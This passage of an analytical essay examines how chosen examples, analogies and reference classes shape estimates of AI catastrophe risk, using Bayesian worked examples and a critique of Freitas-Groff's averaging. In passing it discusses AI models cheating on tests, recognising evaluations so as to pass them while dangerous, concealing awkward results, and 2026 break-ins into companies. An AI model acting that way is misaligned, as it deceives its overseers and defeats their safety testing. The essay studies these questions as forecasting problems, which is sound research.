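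No published experiment seems to have varied the examples people learn about AI and then measured their estimates of the risk. The closest precedent is a 1981 study of foreign policy judgments, in which the psychologist Thomas Gilovich had students read about an imaginary crisis where an aggressive country threatened a small neighbor. Some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others read one with reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. These details had no bearing on the right policy, but students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention. The result makes it plausible that examples affect judgments about AI, although Gilovich's students were choosing a policy, not estimating a probability.

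A direct test would randomly assign people who know little about AI to four groups. One group would learn the skeptics' examples, such as the failed forecasts and Y2K. Another would learn about extinct mammals, contraception and the boat-racing agent. A third would read the main arguments on both sides without any examples, and the last would read about something else. The lessons should be accurate and equally long, and participants should practice applying their examples to new cases, since that is how the students Kuhn described learned to see one problem as like another. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to detect a small difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

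Everyone would estimate the risk before the lessons, right after them and some months later. A difference between the groups would show that examples can change forecasts, but not how. The groups might just have learned different facts. Researchers could check by teaching each group the other's examples. If the estimates then converged, the different facts would explain the earlier gap. If people still favored whatever they had learned first, the early examples would have shaped how they understood the later ones.

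The most useful measurement would come after that exchange. Everyone would read the same account of a new event, such as the Mythos 5 break-in, and say how likely the event would have been if advanced AI were dangerous and how likely if advanced AI were safe. Dividing the first answer by the second gives each person's likelihood ratio. If people who had learned the concerned examples first gave consistently higher ratios, then examples would be changing how people interpret new evidence as well as what they know. Equal ratios would be less conclusive, because an hour's lesson is a weak substitute for the years that Blake's and Wesley's real counterparts have spent with their examples.

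## Whether the two sides' examples can be compared

Two problems from philosophy make it harder for people who learned different examples to weigh them against each other, but neither makes it impossible. Kuhn held that rival scientific theories can lack a common measure, and the same might be true of rival collections of examples. Philosophers of probability add that a new case belongs to many sets of past cases at once, and that nothing marks one set as the correct one.

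### Theories without a common measure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* traces the word "incommensurable" to Greek geometry. The side of a square and its diagonal are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend applied the word to scientific theories in 1962. Kuhn had met the problem as a graduate student in the 1940s, when parts of Aristotle's physics struck him as nonsense until he realized that what translators call "motion" also includes growth and other kinds of change.

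Philosophers distinguish two kinds of incommensurability. In the taxonomic kind, two theories sort the same objects into incompatible categories. Ptolemy's astronomy counted the sun, but not the earth, as a planet, and Copernicus's did the reverse, so nobody could add "planets orbit the sun" to Ptolemy's system without replacing its categories. In the methodological kind, scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope but weigh them differently, and no formula determines which weights are right.

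Bird's psychological explanation is that working through exemplars gives people habits of inference that come to feel like observation. Someone trained in Aristotle's physics sees a moving cart and infers that something is keeping it moving, while someone trained in Newton's looks for a cause only if the motion changes. A writer's reasoning seems full of gaps to a reader who lacks the same habits. Bird expects people who have used these habits longest to find them hardest to give up, though he says his account needs more empirical confirmation.

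A similar gap could exist between an engineer and a philosopher after ten years of fixing software and thinking about evolution, respectively. When a model cheats on a test, the engineer may see a bug, while the philosopher may see a sign of a deeper problem. Neither may be able to state a rule that would persuade the other.

But Kuhn thought incommensurable theories could be compared, as Shan (2018) points out in *Kuhn's "wrong turning" and legacy today*. Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, likewise allows that the word can mean only that comparison is limited. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable, yet we know the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long, and anyone can calculate the ratio more precisely. Kuhn thought a historian could learn an old theory as a second language, without translating it into the modern one. Bird similarly thinks that knowing another writer's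 exemplars well can make that writer's reasoning intelligible.

There is little sign of a taxonomic gap in the AI debate. In the 2023 forecasting project, skeptics and concerned participants could state most of each other's arguments, and they forecast the same carefully defined catastrophe. They sometimes use a phrase such as "human values" in different senses, but a sentence or two of explanation resolves the confusion. They also classify some events differently. The 2026 break-ins, for example, could be seen as faulty containment or as misconduct by the models. But Anthropic moved from the first description towards the second after it reran the episodes, and an experiment could hardly have had that effect if the two descriptions had belonged to incompatible vocabularies.

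The methodological kind fits better. Blake, the skeptic who listed past scares, gave more weight to track records, while his opponent Wesley gave more to reasoning about what a large difference in ability makes possible. Both are reasonable to value, and there is no formula for how much each should count. Bird's habits may explain why each found his own approach natural. But people who disagree about how much weight to give each can still find out which facts would matter to both.

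### Which past cases count

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons is to die within ten years. The insurer faces the reference class problem, because the death rate among smokers gives one answer and the rate among runners gives another. The insurer could look only at people who share all her characteristics, but that group would contain only her.

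Some philosophers thought the problem troubled only those who define probability as a frequency. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that every serious account of probability faces a version of it. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still has to say which facts should guide the belief. Hájek suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic. The woman then has one chance of dying given that she smokes and another given that she runs, and both figures are correct because they are conditional on different facts. That removes the contradiction, but the insurer still has to choose which probability to use when setting a price.

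*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check whether its forecasts were right among smokers, among runners and among people who are both. Forecasts about superintelligent machines can't be checked this way because nobody has a large number of such machines to observe.

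A skeptic groups AI with earlier technologies, an opponent groups it with newly arrived intelligent species, and each says the other chose the wrong class. This kind of dispute, which forecasters call reference class tennis, can go on indefinitely. *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) argues that it ends once people have a model that explains the outcomes. For example, when a government rewards schools for test scores, the schools find ways to raise scores without teaching more. A central bank that targets a certain level of national output has less trouble, because factory managers have too little incentive to fake sales figures on a scale that would distort the total. Anyone who understands these incentives can predict both results without arguing over whether banks belong in the same class as schools.

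There is no agreed model of this kind for a machine far more capable than people. Some parts of the question are easier to answer. For example, researchers can test how often current models cheat when they are rewarded for it, instead of arguing about classes.

Forecasters often call reasoning from past cases "the outside view". In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, urged people to drop the phrase. It originally meant calculating how often something had happened in a suitable set of cases, and psychologists had good evidence that this improves forecasts. But he had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and rejecting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. These uses all benefited from the original method's good reputation. Someone who says that extinction is unlikely "on the outside view" may therefore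 be relying on data about similar cases or only on a sense that the idea is weird.

Yudkowsky replied with a test. Predicting a new case from a class of past cases is reasoning by analogy if the new case differs from them more than they differ from one another. He contrasted this with using how late you were with Christmas presents in previous years to predict how late you will be this year. Another reader objected that even the Christmas forecast assumes this year will be like the others, so the difference is one of degree. That is true, but the difference is very large. It also weakens both sides' examples, because a superhuman machine differs as much from the first humans in Australia as it does from a payroll program.

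Others defended the phrase, saying that people usually make clear what they mean by it and that the real mistake is to speak of "the" outside view when there are several. Kokotajlo's advice is still useful in this debate, because if a skeptic says "I have counted 30 warnings and two came true," others can check the claim.

### Two readers and one success

The choice of class matters less when people argue about what a single piece of evidence implies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two readers start out thinking alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. They then learn that human feedback training has worked well in its first few years. Both think this success was 95% likely if alignment is easy. The worried reader thinks it was 90% likely even if alignment is hard, because weak systems have little reason or ability to misbehave. The hopeful reader puts that figure at 30%.

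For the worried reader, the new probability that alignment is easy is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475/0.925 = 51%.

For the hopeful reader it is 0.475/(0.475 + 0.150) = 76%.

| (All numbers invented) | Worried reader | Hopeful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early success if alignment is easy | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of early success if alignment is hard | 90% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio in favor of "easy" | 1.06 | 3.17 |
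| Belief in "easy" before the news | 50% | 50% |
| Belief in "easy" after a success | 51% | 76% |
| Belief in "easy" if training had failed instead | 33% | 7% |

Both calculations are correct. The readers disagree only about how often early success would occur if alignment were hard, since they agree on what happened, on the rules of probability and on how hard alignment seemed beforehand.

In the last row, a failure is only twice as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy, so belief in "easy" falls to 33%, not to 7%. A worried reader may learn almost nothing from a thousand well-behaved models, because good behavior was likely either way. But to treat one badly behaved model as decisive, that reader needs to explain why that particular failure would be so rare if alignment were easy.

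The success is also evidence about which reader's assumptions are better. Before the news, the worried reader gave success a probability of 92.5%, the average of 95% and 90%, while the hopeful reader gave it only 62.5%. The worried reader therefore predicted the event better, by a ratio of 1.48, even though the event is good news. Someone who began with equal trust in both readers would now put 60% on the worried reader's assumptions and 61% on alignment being easy.

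More successes of the same kind would not settle the disagreement. Suppose training succeeds in eight separate trials, each with the chances in the table. The hopeful reader becomes almost certain that alignment is easy, while the worried reader's confidence that it is easy rises only to 61%. A neutral observer still learns little about which of them to trust. The ratio in the worried reader's favor grows only from 1.48 to 1.65, because by the later trials the hopeful reader has concluded that alignment is easy and also expects success. Two people can therefore watch the same products work for years and disagree more than they did after the first one.

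Dated predictions help because they show whether someone held a likelihood before it became convenient. Cotra, for example, can point to her 2022 story about the well-behaved Alex. Writers who expected visibly strange or hostile behavior by now had in effect chosen a likelihood below 90%, and they should move further towards optimism. Optimists who expected better-trained models not to break into real companies should become somewhat less optimistic.

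An old prediction can't prove that the likelihood was right. Measuring directly how often early success happens when alignment is hard would require known cases where alignment was hard, and nobody can yet identify one among superhuman systems. Researchers can get partial evidence by deliberately training models to have bad aims and checking how often they pass ordinary tests. If most of them passed, the hopeful reader's estimate of 30% would be too low, at least for models like those.

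### News that drives people apart

The two readers at least changed their views in the same direction, but people sometimes respond to the same evidence in opposite ways. In a 1991 study, the psychologist Scott Plous had supporters and opponents of various technologies read the same accounts of breakdowns that stopped short of disaster. Supporters noticed that the safeguards had worked, opponents noticed that the breakdowns had happened, and each group said the accounts had strengthened its view.

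Two people can both reason correctly and still change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, even though this looks like bias. In 2014 the cognitive scientists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp worked out when this can happen. If two people consider only one hypothesis and one piece of evidence, and agree on how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true or false, their beliefs have to move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if the meaning of the evidence depends on another fact they disagree about.

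For AI, that further fact might be whether models can detect when people are testing them. Suppose a new model gets a perfect score on a safety test, and the two readers accept the following made-up probabilities.

| Chance of a perfect score | Model is safe | Model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| It can't recognize tests | 80% | 20% |
| It can recognize tests | 60% | 95% |

The second row assumes that a dangerous model that recognizes a test will take care to pass, while a safe one will behave naturally and sometimes make mistakes. Both readers start with a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. One thinks there is a 10% chance that it can recognize tests, so the probability of a perfect score is 78% if the model is safe and 27.5% if it is dangerous. After a perfect score, this reader's estimate of danger falls to 26%. The other thinks there is a 90% chance that it can recognize tests, so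 the probabilities are 62% and 87.5%, and the same score raises this reader's estimate to 59%.

Neither reader is being stubborn, but they should find out whether the model recognizes tests rather than argue about the score. Researchers can study test recognition separately. Ume, the forecaster who would have been reassured to see an AI system display dangerous abilities, reasoned similarly about whether a clever system would hide them from testers.

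Such explanations are easy to abuse because anyone can invent one after seeing unwelcome evidence. To guard against this, we can ask what else would be true if the explanation were correct. For example, someone who says that models recognize tests should expect them to behave worse when they are convinced that nobody is testing them, and should count it against the explanation if they don't.

### Sorting likenesses from differences

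In her 1960s book *Models and Analogies in Science*, the philosopher Mary Hesse described a way to examine a single comparison, using the example of a gas as a collection of tiny billiard balls. Gas molecules move and collide as the balls do, which she called the positive analogy. The molecules are not colored or shiny like the balls, which is the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the properties that nobody yet knows to be shared or not. Hesse thought this part the most valuable because it shows scientists what to investigate.

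She also required the similarities to be causally relevant. Mars resembles the earth in having two poles and a day of about 24 hours, but neither is a good reason to expect life there. The presence of water would be a better reason, because life as we know it depends on water.

The table applies Hesse's scheme to a favorite example from each side.

| | Large mammals after humans arrived | Y2K |
|---|---|---|
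| Likenesses to AI | The newcomer had abilities that the residents lacked. It did much of its damage while pursuing other aims. | Society depended on the machines. Experts warned of failures before they had tested most of them. |
| Differences from AI | The animals did not design, train or choose the humans. Humans wanted many of them as food. | Engineers knew the fault, the date and the repair. The programs had no aims. |
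| Not yet known | Will AI systems have aims that compete with human needs? Will people notice in time to stop them? | Are experts overestimating the danger of AI, as they did with embedded chips? Will repairs arrive before the worst failures? |

The mammals died out because humans hunted them or changed their habitats, and the animals could not adapt fast enough. Humans' greater ability was only part of the cause, since humans also had to want something that led to the animals' deaths. The example therefore supports a conditional claim, that a much more capable species can destroy others without intending to if what it wants leads to their deaths. Whether AI will want anything like that is part of the neutral analogy, the possible similarities not yet confirmed or ruled out, so the example can't show that the condition holds for AI.

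The biggest difference is that people select, test and retrain AI systems, whereas mammoths could not influence which humans arrived. The comparison fails if training gives AI good aims, but not if training only appears to do so. Scientists also still disagree about how much a changing climate contributed to the loss of large mammals. Africa lost a smaller share of them than Australia or the Americas did, which many attribute to the long time African animals had to adapt to humans. An optimist can fairly use this to argue for gradual change, though the African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt.

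Y2K experts overestimated how many chips would fail because they made their estimates before testing the chips. This part of the Y2K case applies to AI, and skeptics are right to raise it, since people who estimate the danger from superhuman AI have not examined such a system either. But the Y2K experts could correct themselves before January 2000, because a chip behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. A system with aims of its own might behave differently during a test.

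The two examples don't contradict each other, because the mammals show what can happen when a more capable rival has conflicting aims, while the chips bear on how far to trust experts who predict that people will face one. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gives a 20% chance that people will build such a rival and a 30% chance that it would then destroy them, for a total of 6%. Studying the mammals might lead them to raise the 30% to 50%, for a total of 10%. Studying the chips might then lead them to cut the 20% to 10%, which lowers the total to 5%. This calculation uses both sides' examples without deciding whether AI is like Y2K or like the arrival of humans.

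### Averaging the classes

Hesse's method handles one comparison at a time. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff took the bolder approach of collecting many reference classes and averaging the results, and called the outcome a rough starting point from which people should adjust. The table gives the averages for four of the classes, for a 50-year period.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
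|---|---|---|
| Species lost when a more intelligent or invasive species appears | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Extinction caused by a threatening invention | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| Human extinction from other known threats, such as asteroids | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

The classes cover quite different things, from car recalls to species losing their habitat or going extinct. Even within a class, the result depends heavily on which cases are counted. By one estimate, half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. Among all mammal species, 16% are projected to die out within the next century. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by only about 0.6 percentage points.

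The figure for inventions, the class that skeptics would choose, is equally sensitive to how one counts them. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard neutral assumption, under which the next threatening invention has a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of causing extinction if the previous n did not. That chance is about 6% if history contains seven such inventions and 0.6% if it contains 80. Counting all explosives as one invention therefore gives a higher estimate than counting dynamite and TNT separately.

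Freitas-Groff also estimates the share of available resources, such as land and living matter, that a newly superintelligent species controls within 50 years. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 5.99%, more than 400 times the geometric mean of 0.0141%. Both figures are shares of resources, not probabilities of extinction.

An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, so the largest ones have the most influence. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, so one tiny estimate can greatly lower the result. Freitas-Groff produces many tiny estimates by dividing each figure for humans by the number of great ape species (8) or primate species (450), reasoning that the other apes and primates are intelligent too and have not taken over the world. The method also divides by the number of genera in each group (4 and 72). The 50% for extinct large animals becomes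 6.25% for an average great ape species and 0.11% for an average primate species. The arithmetic mean of those three figures is 19%. The geometric mean, calculated from odds as Freitas-Groff does, is 4%.

Much of the remaining gap in the resource figures seems to come from a mistake. The lowest estimate of the share that such a species eventually controls is 1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰. Humans and their domesticated animals make up 0.016% of all living matter, and dividing that by 450 gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is more than 2,000 times larger. Getting the published number requires dividing 0.016% by 8, 450, 4 and 72 in succession, although the method calls for only one of these divisions at a time. The 50-year minimum, 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹, is half the published number.

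If every estimate gets equal weight, repeated division gives an arithmetic mean of 11% and a geometric mean of 0.02% for the eventual share, close to the published 12% and 0.028%. Dividing only once gives 14% and about 1%. Correcting this error hardly changes the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean roughly fiftyfold, so the error mainly affects readers who rely on the geometric mean.

Freitas-Groff averages across all the classes in two ways, which give estimates of 3.75% and 0.032% for extinction within 50 years. The first is over 100 times the second. The median skeptic and the median concerned forecaster in the 2023 project differed by a factor of about 170, so the choice of averaging method can create a disagreement almost as large as the one that averaging was meant to resolve.

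One reason to prefer the arithmetic mean here is that the geometric mean gives far too little weight to the possibility that the higher-risk class is the right one. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the right class gives 10% and a 50% chance that it gives 0.001%, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean, about 5%. The geometric mean is only about 0.1%. Forecasters have grounds for using geometric means to combine several people's judgments, but reference classes are not people with overlapping information.

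Dividing by the number of primates is also debatable. It makes sense for someone who thinks a superhuman machine might turn out to be as harmless to others as a gibbon. But the worry is about a machine more capable than any existing species, and on that view humans are the only comparable case, since no other species has ever been more capable than all the rest. The hundreds of extinctions all resulted from the arrival of that one species, so no statistical method can make them count as hundreds of independent cases.

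Freitas-Groff answers the complaint about reference class tennis by pointing out that the exercise at least shows which classes a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number, and this is its best use. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.01% has to give nearly all the weight to threats such as asteroids and almost none to the history of species, and can then explain that weighting.

### Examples chosen by an advocate

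Most people hear these examples in an argument, from someone who chose them to win it. Listeners should adjust for that, sometimes by a surprising amount.

Suppose a listener wants to know whether warnings about technology are usually sound, and that either 70% or 30% of past warnings proved false. The chance that three warnings drawn at random are all false is 34.3% in the first case (0.7³) and 2.7% in the second (0.3³). Three false warnings are almost 13 times as likely in the first case, so drawing them is strong evidence that most warnings are false.

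Now suppose that an advocate looks through 20 past warnings and presents three false ones. Finding at least three is almost certain if 70% of warnings are false, but there is still a 96% chance of it if only 30% are. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.04, so the same three stories are almost no evidence for the higher rate.

The same discount applies to a writer concerned about AI risk who cites extinct mammals, contraception and a boat that goes in circles. It doesn't apply to examples meant only to show that something is possible. Conversely, when a well-informed advocate searches hard and offers only a poor example, the listener has some reason to think that no better one exists.

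Researchers can avoid picking cases that favor one side by setting the rule for choosing them before looking at how they turned out. For example, they could take every warning about a new technology that a particular science magazine printed between 1950 and 1990, then have people who don't know the study's purpose judge how each one turned out. The sample would still reflect the magazine editors' preferences, but neither side would have picked it.

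### Whether to drop analogies

Matthew Barnett, whose argument about GPT-4 and human values set off the dispute with MIRI's writers, went further in 2024 and proposed that people largely stop arguing about AI risk by analogy. He had collected comparisons of AI to alien visitors, octopuses, engineered viruses and demons, and thought they gave people a detailed picture of AI without any evidence that real systems resemble it. He asked why one speaker had compared training AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and tear your face off as an adult, rather than a golden retriever.

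The chimpanzee example shows that upbringing can fail to change an animal's nature, and the dog example shows that thousands of years of breeding can change it a great deal. Neither shows whether AI will be more like the chimpanzee or the dog. Barnett still accepts analogies that explain an idea, and he accepts past cases as evidence if someone has searched for all the relevant ones. Otherwise he wants detailed arguments about AI itself.

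Several readers objected. One pointed out that Barnett expects AI to be a familiar part of society because current trends will continue, and that this too depends on an informal judgment about what counts as continuing a trend. Nobody has a detailed model of future AI to use instead, and an openly stated analogy is at least easy to criticize. Another argued that most people need something concrete, and suggested that anyone who offers an analogy should also offer a competing one and explain where AI falls between the two. A third said that analogies quickly reveal where two people's ideas about AI differ.

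Using pairs is the most practical of these suggestions. Considering the chimpanzee and the golden retriever together raises the question of whether training AI is more like bringing up a wild animal or breeding a tame one, which neither example raises alone. Engineers choose which versions of a model to keep and alter its connections directly, which resembles breeding more than upbringing. But breeders select for behavior they can see, so the comparison also explains how a hidden fault could survive in a model.

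The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, by Matthijs Maas, surveys 55 descriptions of AI without trying to eliminate any of them. Maas sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what effects it has. Each description draws policymakers' attention to certain problems. Calling AI a product suggests safety rules and recalls, while calling it a weapon suggests controls on who may have it. Calling it a "black box" emphasizes its opacity, but can also make people forget that someone chose how the system was built.

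Metaphors can affect which policies people prefer, but the effect is limited. In a 2011 experiment that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law enforcement more often, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Most of the "virus" group still preferred law enforcement.

A metaphor can be wrong when it contains a factual claim, although Maas writes that metaphors can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. In lawsuits over image generators, artists' lawyers called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. Critics replied that the programs store no such copies and work more like an inspector who measures every painting in a gallery. An expert witness can investigate whether the software contains the copies. The Institute for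 Law & AI warns that analogies can attribute features to a technology that it doesn't have.

Barnett is right that an argument should not end with an analogy, but it can reasonably start with one if the next step is to ask, as Hesse did, which similarities matter and which are still unknown.

### Agreeing on the odds beforehand

The remaining method is to agree on what an observation would mean before anyone makes it. The participants in the 2023 project did something like this, but they mostly chose events they hoped would reveal a disagreement. The two readers of the training result already disagree about what ordinary success implies, so they should instead look for a test that both would interpret in nearly the same way.

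Suppose researchers plan to train a model on work that its supervisors can't fully judge, while a separate panel of experts secretly checks the results. Both readers write down how likely the model is to perform honestly. If alignment is easy, both say 90%. If it is hard, the worried reader says 40% and the hopeful reader says 35%. These numbers are invented too, but the pattern is plausible, because the worried reader explained away early success by saying that people could still check the work.

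After the original success, the worried reader was at 51% and the hopeful reader at 76%. If the model now performs honestly, they rise to 70% and 89%. If it cheats, they fall to 15% and 33%. Either result moves both readers a long way in the same direction and shrinks the gap between them from 25 percentage points to 18 or 19, whereas eight more successes of the old kind would have widened it.

The readers also have to agree on what counts as cheating and who decides. If the model leaves out an awkward result and mentions it only when asked, the hopeful reader could call this clumsiness, the worried reader could call it concealment, and both could claim to have been right. They can prevent most such disputes by grading a few sample transcripts together before the experiment and having the real ones graded by a judge who doesn't know which model wrote them. They should also publish their four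 likelihoods with a date, so that neither can revise them after seeing the result.
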